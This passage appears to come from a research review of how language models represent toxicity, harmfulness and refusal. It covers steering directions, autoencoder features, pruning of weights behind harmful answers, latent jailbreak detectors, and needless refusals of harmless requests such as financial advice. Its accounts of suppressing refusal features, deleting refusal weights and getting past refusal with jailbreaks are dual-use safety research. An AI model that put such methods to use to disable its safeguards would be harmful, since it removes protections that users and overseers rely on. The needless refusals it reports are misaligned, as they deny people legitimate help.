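Sparse autoencoders are another way to choose directions. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) fed a list of profanities and insults to autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They recorded the most active features and discarded by hand those that seemed irrelevant, which left three to eight per layer. Switching these features off lowered toxicity on the challenge prompts by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma.

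Subtracting a feature's direction at every token had a larger effect. In GPT-2, toxicity fell almost to zero at the highest strengths, but nearly all the text was incoherent by then, and incoherent text is unlikely to be insulting. Gemma's toxicity fell to 0.11 at the highest strength, and its fluency hardly changed. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks were stable for both models, so such scores can stay stable even when the quality of free text collapses completely.

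Steering Gemma away from toxic text worked less well with a larger dictionary of features. With 65,000 features instead of 16,000, the toxicity of its text after steering was 0.062 higher on average, apparently because broad toxic features had split into narrower ones. Steering with several of the narrow features together reduced the gap to 0.01.

Goyal and colleagues also asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma about toxic language, including the history of a swear word and why racial slurs are harmful. They steered it only at tokens where a toxic feature was active. Its answers stayed similar to its usual ones, although it censored or altered some of the offensive words. This suggests that steering can reduce a model's use of toxic words without removing its ability to explain them. The evidence is limited because the researchers judged only a few answers, by reading them. The steering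 was also inactive for most of each explanation, so the test doesn't show that using and explaining toxic words rely on separate parts of the model.

### Attention heads

Attention heads also affect toxic wording. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, tried to reconstruct the output of each head in Mistral-7B from the unembedding vectors of toxic words alone. The better the reconstruction, the more they considered the head to specialise in toxicity. They then reversed the sign of the most specialised heads' outputs and counted toxic responses, relative to the unedited model:

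| Heads reversed | RealToxicityPrompts | RealToxicityPrompts, random heads | TET | TET, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

TET is a set of prompts that people designed to provoke harmful responses. Reversing 32 heads, about 3% of the total, reduced the number of toxic responses by a third on one dataset and by half on the other. A reversed head suppresses the words it used to promote, which has a larger effect than just removing its contribution. The results show that these heads can influence toxicity, but probably overstate how much they normally contribute. Pettyjohn and colleagues found more effective targets outside the attention heads in both GPT-2 and their 8-billion-parameter model.

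### Steering only when it is needed

Steering at every token also disturbs harmless text. Two existing methods, CAST and DSAS, reduce this problem by checking the hidden state first. CAST steers only when the state is close enough to a chosen direction, while DSAS uses a probe to set the strength. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add a check for each number in the hidden state:

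$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

Here $v$ is the average difference between non-toxic and toxic hidden states, $\alpha$ is the strength, $g(h)$ is the check from CAST or DSAS, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The list $m^{\text{sep}}$ has a 1 for every position that reliably distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text and a 0 elsewhere. The list $m^{\text{post}}$ has a 1 only where the current value fits toxic text better than non-toxic text. If a position averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on non-toxic text, with the same spread on both, the method changes it only when its value is above 1.

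To preserve general abilities, Fereidouni and colleagues compared methods at the strongest setting that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered the probability of the right answer on MMLU by at most 3%. In Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with both extra checks. In Qwen-3 1.7B, the figures were 6.42%, 4.06% and 2.32%.

Most of the gain came from checking whether activations represent toxicity now, rather than from selecting the ones that can represent it. With DSAS on Gemma, toxicity was 2.06% when the method only selected informative positions and 1.26% when it only checked current values. AURA, by contrast, damps the same neurons by the same proportion in every text.

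### Polite harm

All of these experiments depend on what a classifier counts as toxic. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) tested DExperts, which adjusts a model's next-word probabilities using one model trained on toxic comments and another trained on non-toxic ones. With GPT-2 Small, every continuation they tested on RealToxicityPrompts scored as safe, compared with 98.5% on ToxiGen, a dataset of prejudice expressed politely, without slurs. The true gap may be larger, because standard classifiers are worse at recognising politely worded hate.

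Suau and colleagues found a related weakness in AURA, which failed against some instructions that told the model to be unethical or foolish, probably because the toxic Jigsaw sentences don't include those ideas. A fluent, polite answer to a dangerous request could also receive a toxicity score near zero, and the neurons, heads and directions that promote insults might play no part in producing it.

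## Which internal signals make a model refuse?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many open models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream, according to the research post *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. The finding does not show whether the direction represents harm in the request, with refusal following automatically, or only the decision to refuse.

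### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed markers that show the user's turn has ended. Both positions have access to the entire request.

At each position, the researchers averaged the hidden states for harmful requests that the model refused, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$, and for harmless ones that it answered, $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$. One can then score any other hidden state $h$ by which average it resembles more:

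$$s(h) = \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

These two groups alone can't separate harm from refusal, because in both of them the model did what it should. The informative cases are its mistakes:

| Mistake | Closer at the end of the request to | Closer at the end of the prompt to |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a harmless request | Harmless requests | Refused requests |
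| Answered a harmful request | Harmful requests | Answered requests |

The hidden state at the end of the request therefore reflects whether the request is harmful, and the hidden state at the end of the prompt reflects what the model is about to do. Zhao and colleagues object to their own reading that the model might have misjudged these requests by the end of the prompt, in which case the hidden state there would also represent harm.

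They tested this with steering. They computed a harmfulness direction by taking the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests at the first position, and took a refusal direction from the second. Zhao and colleagues report in their slides that the two directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so recognising harm now required an affirmative word.

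| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm in both cases. A direction that only promoted refusal would not have produced "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is less clear. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, but it turned "Certainly" into "No" for harmful requests, so it may just promote negative words whatever the question. Under either interpretation, the refusal direction doesn't represent harm.

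Many needless refusals therefore seem to happen even though the model has represented the request as harmless. More examples of what counts as harmful might do little to prevent them, because the error comes later, in the step from harmfulness to refusal. Other needless refusals probably start earlier, with a misreading of the request. In an apparent example from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a prompt about hugging activated a feature for sexual content, which influenced refusal more than any other feature did.

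*HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and describes a fine-tuning method that links them in both the prompt and the response. It reports that the method improves safety without reducing general ability. The method should help when a model represents a request as harmful but complies anyway, but it would also make the model more likely to refuse a harmless request that it misclassifies as harmful.

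### From particular dangers to a refusal

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions may differ between types of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B (*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). For each of seven harm categories, they identified the autoencoder features that most influenced refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. The researchers called these refusal features and the others harm features.

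Suppressing the refusal features made the models comply much more often than suppressing the harm features did, even when the harm features came from the same category as the request. In Llama, suppressing harm features alone rarely stopped a refusal.

The harm features might then have been irrelevant, so Yeo and colleagues tested whether they feed into the refusal features. They suppressed the harm features and measured how much this reduced the refusal features' activations and the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal. For comparison, they did the same with a random set of 100 times as many features.

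| Model | Fall in refusal features, harm features suppressed | Fall in refusal features, random features suppressed | Fall in probability of "I", harm features suppressed | Fall in probability of "I", random features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that the harm features help activate the refusal features, but it is less certain that the two groups are named correctly. Yeo and colleagues sorted features by how many categories shared them rather than by meaning, so a feature for a style of refusal specific to one category would count as a harm feature. They also searched only among features that point in roughly the same direction as refusal. If harmfulness is nearly perpendicular to refusal, as in Llama 2, this search could miss many of the features that represent it.

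Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic worked backwards from the word "I" in Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The path starts with features for words such as "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia", which activate features for the dangers of mixing cleaning products. Separate features respond to the format of a dialogue between a person and an assistant. The path then passes through a cluster of features for harmful requests from a person, a cluster for situations in which the assistant should refuse, and a cluster that promotes "I" at the start of a refusal. The boundaries between these three clusters are fuzzy.

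The trace also contains a branch that the model doesn't normally use, with features for warning the user. The assistant and refusal features inhibit these warning features. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because the model was heavily trained to give a standard apology, even where a warning would have been more appropriate.

They tested the path by suppressing one cluster at a time:

| Suppressed features | What the model wrote |
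|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing the products | An advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | Something closer to a public safety notice |
| Dialogue format | An immediate warning |

The second result is the most informative because it shows that the representation of the danger and the decision to refuse have partly separate effects. Without the general signal for a harmful request, the model no longer refused, but its output still reflected the specific danger. Zhao and colleagues found much the same thing using different methods in other models. However, the researchers pushed features to negative multiples of their usual values, so the experiments probably exaggerate how much each cluster normally contributes.

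Lindsey and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning connects many separate harms to a common refusal. The exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo* provides some support. Steering the instruction-tuned model with harmfulness directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect of the expected kind, and directions from any stage after pretraining worked much better. So something like a harmfulness signal exists before alignment training, and that training then seems to strengthen it or connect it more closely to behaviour.

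### What the trace leaves out

A trace like this shows which active features raised the probability of one word. It doesn't show why the attention heads attended to particular tokens, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model and treats them as fixed. It can therefore miss the most important step. In a jailbreak that partly worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model began to comply and then broke off to refuse. When researchers held the attention patterns fixed, suppressing one group of features mostly made the model refuse more directly. When they let the patterns change, the same edit made it continue to comply.

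The method is also poor at explaining why something didn't happen. When the jailbroken model started its harmful answer, the trace showed which features produced the words but not why the refusal features stayed inactive, which is often the more important question for security. Lindsey and colleagues looked for likely features by hand and found two that were active at only about 30% and 10% of the levels they reached when the model refused a direct request. They suspected that the model had represented the dangerous subject without connecting it to the request for instructions. Activating a feature for that combination could make the model refuse at once, which supports their explanation, but they had to come up with it themselves.

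Each trace also includes uninterpretable error terms for whatever the replacement network fails to reproduce. The researchers then remove minor connections and group the remaining features by hand, which is partly why the path from danger to refusal looks simple.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also declines questions it can't answer, but through a different path. It apologises for not knowing when asked which sport the made-up "Michael Batkin" plays. Features for being unable to answer are active by default in a dialogue, and features for familiar names inhibit them. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model named a sport for Batkin, often chess. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, so this account is incomplete too.

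### One direction, several or a cone?

The recent evidence for a single direction applies mainly to safety refusals. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction is enough to control them, even when the prompt also tells the model to refuse. Several methods of choosing a direction each produced one that worked, so a direction that works isn't necessarily the only one. Outside safety refusals, a set of five directions did not reliably control refusal.

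Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* that refusal involves several directions in a model's hidden states. They built 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, including dangerous requests, ambiguous questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and harmless requests that look dangerous. For each set, they computed a direction as the average difference between the model's hidden states on those prompts and on prompts it should answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Some of the differences between directions could come from the prompts' topics rather than from refusal.

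When Joad and colleagues added these directions to the hidden state, however, all of them had much the same effect. As the strength increased, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. Removing the safety direction, by contrast, nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined 30 to 50% of the requests that were unclear, impossible or based on the idea that it has a body.

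An example with invented numbers shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model has one signal for danger and a perpendicular one for missing information, and later layers trigger a refusal whenever their strengths add up to more than 1.

| Request | Danger signal | Missing-information signal | Sum | Response | Response without the danger signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | Refuses | Answers |
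| Unclear | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers | Answers |
| Recipe, 2.0 added to either signal | 2.0 or 0 | 0 or 2.0 | 2.0 | Refuses | Depends on which signal |

Strengthening either signal makes the model refuse the recipe, so the two look interchangeable in a steering test and can be distinguished only by removing one.

The example also illustrates the third view, that refusal corresponds to a cone. A cone contains every mixture of a few directions $r_i$ with weights that are not negative:

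$$\Big\{\sum_i \lambda_i r_i \ :\ \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

Any such mixture of the two signals would push the example model towards refusal. Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which fell into loose groups by meaning. They consider this consistent with earlier work that described refusal as a cone, but they didn't test whether mixtures of the groups also cause refusal.

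*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) divides a refusal direction in another way, using an autoencoder with 32,768 features. It finds that the direction consists of style features, including hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Only one of them produces the word that opens the refusal, and the paper attributes the direction's causal effect to that word. The analysis compares 147 refusals with 402 wrong answers, so it may apply better to questions a model can't answer than to dangerous ones. The direction's links to the other features are also only correlations.

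Distinguishing what can control refusal from what normally produces it resolves much of the dispute. One direction can be enough to control safety refusals, although the mechanism that normally produces them has more parts. The disagreement about other refusals remains. Joad and colleagues found that a single direction computed from all 11 sets of prompts broadly suppressed every kind of refusal, which is hard to reconcile with the later study, where five directions failed. The two studies may have tested different kinds of request.

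### Steering away from needless refusals

If researchers can control refusal with a few directions, they might also stop a model from refusing harmless requests, such as one for instructions on making a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods for this on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They adapted each method to preserve refusals of harmful requests. One method, partial orthogonalisation, finds a direction for needless refusals and subtracts the part it shares with the direction for warranted ones.

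The table gives the results for partial orthogonalisation before and after steering. Safety is 1 minus the average harmfulness score a separate classifier gave the answers. The last column uses 100 harmful requests, each combined with 25 known jailbreaks.

| Model | Answers to harmless but alarming requests | MMLU score | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
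| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 → 1.00 | 0.55 → 0.54 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.52 → 0.87 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 → 0.92 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.35 → 0.55 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.50 |

Steering greatly reduced needless refusals and barely changed general knowledge or safety on plain harmful requests. But safety on jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by between 0.05 and 0.30. Someone who ran only the other tests would probably approve the steered models. The largest fall was in Llama-3.1-8B, which lost more than half of its original resistance with one method. Results were similar without the adaptation meant to protect safety. General ability did not fall much with four of the five methods, but the fifth cut Qwen's MMLU score from 0.62 to 0.33.

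Goyal and Daumé suggest that this happens because the hidden states for jailbroken requests lie close to those for harmless ones at the last token of the prompt, so an edit that favours answering harmless requests also affects jailbroken ones. Their evidence is only a two-dimensional plot, but the explanation agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the hidden state at the last token reflects what the model is about to do more than whether the request is harmful. Deciding when to steer based on the hidden state at the end of the request, rather than at the last token of the prompt, might avoid some of the damage, although jailbreaks could weaken the harmfulness signal there too.

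Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured a wider range of side effects. Their benchmark, earlier called SteeringControl, covers 18 datasets. For refusal, they tested only edits that suppress it, so the results don't directly describe attempts to reduce needless refusals. They summarise the side effects as

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} \left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

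where $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$ and the sum covers the $n$ datasets that the steering was not meant to affect. The measure counts improvements as well as losses. It can also hide a large change in one place: if one score out of four falls by 20 points and the others stay the same, $E$ is 10.

Suppressing refusal changed scores in nearly every area. Models became more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with the user, and did more to prolong conversations. Their accuracy on questions of everyday morality fell by up to 26%. Performance on morality dropped severely in Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed in Qwen-2.5-7B, so removing refusal doesn't always make a model less moral in other ways. The largest loss in the benchmark was 76%, in social behaviours such as sycophancy, but that is the maximum across all the kinds of steering tested, including steering against bias and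 false statements.

Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. As in the study by Goyal and Daumé, the usual tests of general ability would have missed the side effects. Siu and colleagues suspect that superposition causes the side effects, since a direction for refusal may overlap with directions for unrelated behaviours, but they didn't test this. Steering only when a prompt resembled the intended targets, as some toxicity methods do, reduced but didn't eliminate the side effects of suppressing refusal.

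### Harmfulness signals as detectors

If a model still represents a request as harmful when it fails to refuse, that signal could trigger a separate safeguard. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by whether its hidden states are closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. It correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. Latent Guard was also clearly better at recognising harmless requests that the model had refused, and it was competitive on the other tests. The signal stayed largely unchanged after fine-tuning that taught the model to accept harmful requests.

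Jailbreaks weaken the harm signal more in some models than in others. Yeo and colleagues compared plainly worded harmful requests, which the models refused, with disguised versions, which they answered. The disguise reduced the activation of refusal features by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama. It reduced the activation of harm features by 49% in Gemma but only 10% in Llama. A detector that relied on harm features would therefore lose much more of its signal in Gemma.

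It also matters whether a detector responds to harm or to refusal. Yeo and colleagues trained probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, then tested whether they could tell disguised harmful requests that the model answered from plain harmful ones. Probes that used only refusal features were right 86% of the time for Gemma and 75% for Llama, compared with 68% and 51% for probes on the full hidden state. The researchers count this as a success for the refusal features. But the Llama probe on the full hidden state scored badly because it labelled 97% of the disguised requests as harmful, which a content moderator would consider correct. This doesn't show that the probe recognises harm, however, since it also labelled nearly all the plain harmful requests as harmful and the comparison included no harmless ones.

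Latent Guard is a research prototype, and its figures come from test sets. In deployment, the rate of false alarms would matter at least as much as the share of attacks detected. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, a detector that caught 75% of harmful requests and flagged 1% of harmless ones would, out of a million requests, catch 75 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one flagged request in 100 would be harmful. An operator could still use such a detector to choose which requests get a slower, more accurate check, but blocking everything it flags would add needless refusals.

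## Is there a separate mechanism for producing harmful answers?

Signals for harm and refusal help explain whether a model answers a dangerous request, but not how it writes the answer when it fails to refuse. To test whether harmful answers depend on a separate set of weights, Orgad and colleagues deleted individual weights from aligned models and checked which abilities remained.

### Scoring a weight

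Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), needs examples of harmful requests with harmful answers. The researchers get the answers from the model itself, with its refusal bypassed. The loss on an answer is $\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request})$, which is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. Each weight $W$ then gets a score, averaged over 412 requests:

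$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

The gradient $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial W$ is how fast the loss rises as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-W$, so the loss changes by roughly $-I(W)$. If the score $I(W)$ is negative, deleting the weight should raise the loss and make the harmful answer less likely. If the score is positive, the weight already makes the harmful answer less likely, so the researchers keep it.

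Many weights that help with harmful answers also help with everything else. The researchers therefore compute the same score on 412 ordinary instructions and their answers, this time ignoring the sign, since a weight with a large effect in either direction may be worth keeping. They delete the weights in the top fraction $q$ for harmful answers, except those that are also in the top fraction $p$ for ordinary ones. Three invented weights show how this works:

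| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful answers | Score | Expected change in loss if deleted | Size of score on ordinary answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0.01 | Delete |
| B | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0.25 | Keep |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.01 | Keep |

Weight B matters more than A for harmful answers, but deleting it would also damage ordinary ones.

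Exceptions like B seem to be common. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers set $q$ to 0.004% of the weights but report deleting only about 0.0005 to 0.001% of each model. By these figures, at least three quarters of Llama's top weights for harmful answers were also important for ordinary tasks. B-TAP therefore searches for a separable part of the ability to give harmful answers, and finding one doesn't mean the whole ability is separable.

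### What the deletions remove

In a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.001% is about 80,000 weights. Orgad and colleagues deleted this tiny share from the instruction-tuned versions of three models and measured how harmful their answers were on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1. The table gives results with refusal bypassed by the strongest combination of methods in their main tests:

| Model | Harmfulness before pruning | Largest cut for at most 5 points of trivia accuracy | Harmfulness after pruning, different set of requests |
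|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 82% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 95% | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 91% | 0.46 |

The first two columns of results use different requests from the same collection that supplied the examples for scoring weights. The last column uses another collection, on which the unpruned Llama scored 0.67, so pruning cut Llama's score by about half on less familiar requests. The largest model could still give a good deal of harmful help. With five other ways of bypassing refusal, the reductions ranged from 32% to more than 99%. At one intermediate setting, the pruned Llama scored slightly higher than the original, 0.245 against 0.218.

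A pruned model that can still refuse usually goes back to refusing. If the researchers have also removed its ability to refuse, it often writes incoherent or repetitive text. Two of their examples from Qwen2.5-14B consist of the letter "I" repeated. Refusals usually begin with "I", so the pruning may still be pushing the model towards a refusal it can no longer complete.

The pruned models kept most of their general ability. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B, and the trivia answers stayed as coherent as before. The largest loss was in following instructions, partly because the pruned models refused more often.

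### Three controls

Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect on harmfulness or general ability. The random weights matched the originals in size and in how they were spread across the model's matrices, so the result depends on which weights the researchers delete.

In the second control, the researchers kept the top-scoring weights and deleted the next group in the ranking. This made the models less harmful, but by less than deleting the top-scoring weights did, and the difference was largest under the strongest bypass. In Llama, it also did more damage to instruction following. The weights that matter for harmful answers therefore don't form a group with a sharp boundary, although the highest-ranked ones matter most.

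The third control applied B-TAP to factual knowledge. If the method could separate any ability from the rest, its success with harmful answers would reveal little about them. Deleting weights for trivia questions lowered trivia accuracy and harmful ability roughly in proportion, so the method doesn't work equally well on every ability. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a useful answer to a dangerous request usually needs facts. A narrower ability, such as writing in rhyme, would have been a closer match. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may be separable too.

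### One mechanism for many kinds of harm?

To find out whether different harms depend on the same weights, the researchers used one type of harm to choose which weights to prune, then tested the pruned model on another. They removed any request that belonged to both types, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Pruning the weights chosen with malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and nearly all the other pairs gave similar results.

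The sets of weights also overlapped considerably between harm types, while their overlap with weights for trivia questions was close to zero. The low overlap with trivia weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because the selection rule had already excluded weights that matter for ordinary instructions. The transfer between harm types is better evidence, because the method does not guarantee it.

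All the example answers comply with requests that the model was trained to refuse, and many have the same step-by-step format. The deleted weights could therefore support giving that kind of answer on any forbidden subject, rather than producing harmful content as such. Earlier versions of the study made a stronger claim in their titles, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*. The current version refers only to components that harm types share, which fits the evidence better.

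Research on activations also suggests that models represent harm with a mixture of parts shared across categories and parts specific to each. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) removes the general harmfulness direction from the signal for each category of harm. What remains can still encode harmfulness and trigger refusal. It can also strengthen the general signal in later layers, even though the two are perpendicular where the researchers intervene. The evidence comes from three models of similar size.

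### What alignment training changes

B-TAP separates harmful answers from other abilities much better in aligned models than in most base models. With a loss of at most 5 points in trivia accuracy, it could reduce harmfulness by 92% in the aligned Llama-3.1-8B but by only 48% in the base version. The two Qwen base models were exceptions, with reductions of about 93%. They already refused or cautioned in 40 to 48% of their responses, so their pretraining data probably contained some examples of refusal.

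Olmo 3, with its published checkpoints, allows a comparison across training stages. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness for the same loss of trivia accuracy:

| Olmo 3 after | Refusal bypassed, but the model can return to it | Ability to refuse also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | not tested |
| Training on long documents | 70.4% | not tested |
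| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning Olmo 3 works mainly by making it refuse again. Pruning raised its refusal rate from 46% to 96%, and much of the benefit disappeared when the model couldn't refuse. From DPO onward, pruning also damages the harmful answer itself. This change is separate from learning to refuse, which Olmo 3 does mostly during supervised fine-tuning.

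Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, resembles Olmo 3 before DPO. Pruning reduced its harmfulness by 66% when it could refuse and by 12% when it couldn't. Instruction training alone is therefore not enough to make harmful answers separable.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training concentrates the ability to give harmful answers in a smaller, more separable set of weights, an effect they call mechanistic compression. There is good evidence that alignment training plays a role, but not that DPO specifically is responsible. In Olmo 3, DPO is applied on top of earlier training, so the cause could be preference pairs, more safety data or simply more training. The researchers say that settling this would take a more controlled experiment.

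DPO could reorganise a model even though Lee and colleagues found that it hardly changed the weights of a small one. A weight's score depends on its gradient as well as its value, and the gradient depends on the rest of the network, so many small changes elsewhere could make a weight critical without altering it.

### Producing, refusing, recognising and explaining

Orgad and colleagues measured all four harm-related abilities after deleting the weights for harmful answers. Except for refusal rates, these results come from tests with refusal bypassed:

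| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Harmful requests recognised as harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests recognised as harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1–5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

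Pruning damaged the models' ability to recognize harmful content and explain why it is harmful, but did not remove it. The pruned Llama classified nearly a third of harmless requests as harmful, which would be a serious problem in moderation. Without the bypass, both pruned models also refused almost every request to explain why something was harmful, so an ordinary user would have trouble getting at the knowledge still in the weights.

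In the reverse experiment, the researchers deleted weights that support refusal. Refusals fell to between 4 and 19%, and the models gave harmful answers fluently. Together, the two results form a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of a system impairs one function but spares another, and damage to a different part does the opposite. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe this as neuroscience's gold standard for showing that functions are separate.

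However, a single control that shifts the model between refusing and complying would produce the same pattern, because more refusals would mean fewer harmful answers, and vice versa. But harmful answers remained impaired when the model couldn't refuse, which counts against this explanation.

Refusal also appears to be concentrated in fewer layers than the ability to produce harmful answers. Deleting refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers, 11 to 16% of each model's layers, had as much effect as deleting them everywhere. The researchers found no comparably small group of layers for harmful answers. They needed half the layers in Llama, and even half was not enough in the Qwen models.

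*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) supports the view that refusal is localised, using a different method. Copying MLP weights from aligned models into their unaligned counterparts restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying attention weights did, and one block of middle layers had the strongest effect. But copying additional aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusal, so the parts depend on one another.

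Harmful answers and refusal are the only pair of abilities with a clear double dissociation. Deleting refusal weights also impaired recognition and explanation. One such version of Qwen fluently explained that a request to pirate software was harmful because "pirate software" is ambiguous. Removing recognition from Qwen had little effect on explanation, but in Llama the attempt also damaged trivia accuracy and coherence.

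Psychologists have long argued about whether a system must have separate modules if different kinds of damage impair different abilities. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a 1995 network by Plaut that read both concrete and abstract words. Concrete words had more features of meaning and relied more on the network's recurrent connections, while abstract words relied more on its feed-forward ones. Damaging either set of connections impaired the reading of one kind of word more than the other, although the network had no separate module for either kind. Harmful answers and refusals might likewise use the same parts of a model to different degrees.

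*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* suggests that apparent double dissociations could also be the extremes of ordinary random variation in a network with a single mechanism. This is less likely here because the effects were large, appeared in several models and did not occur with random deletions.

Orgad and colleagues also point out that the sets of weights for the four abilities hardly overlap. This is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because different weights can evidently belong to the same mechanism. The paper's two methods of choosing refusal weights had similar effects on behaviour, but in Llama the two sets of weights overlapped by only 0.02%.

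### Is it a mechanism?

A full description of a mechanism would identify its parts and explain how they turn a request into a harmful answer. B-TAP supplies only a list of weights. Nobody has described what each weight responds to, which others it works with, or in what order, whereas Gao and colleagues did this for the neurons that close a quotation mark. The harmful-answer weights are spread over many layers, which suggests that such a description would be long.

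Orgad and colleagues claim that the weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers. They are not sufficient, since a model that keeps only these weights collapses. Writing malware also takes grammar, programming and general knowledge, which the selection rule is designed to protect. "Necessary" is a little strong, because the pruned models still scored 0.13 to 0.46 in the hardest test. The weights are important, but other parts of the model can do some of the same work.

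The deleted weights also affect harmless answers. When asked for ordinary financial advice, the unpruned Llama refused 2% of the time and the pruned one 70%. After pruning, Qwen2.5-14B apologised in 73% of its answers, up from none, but usually still gave the advice. Finance is a sensitive test because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading. The deleted weights seem to be used for answering questions on or near the subjects a model has learned to refuse, including some legitimate questions.

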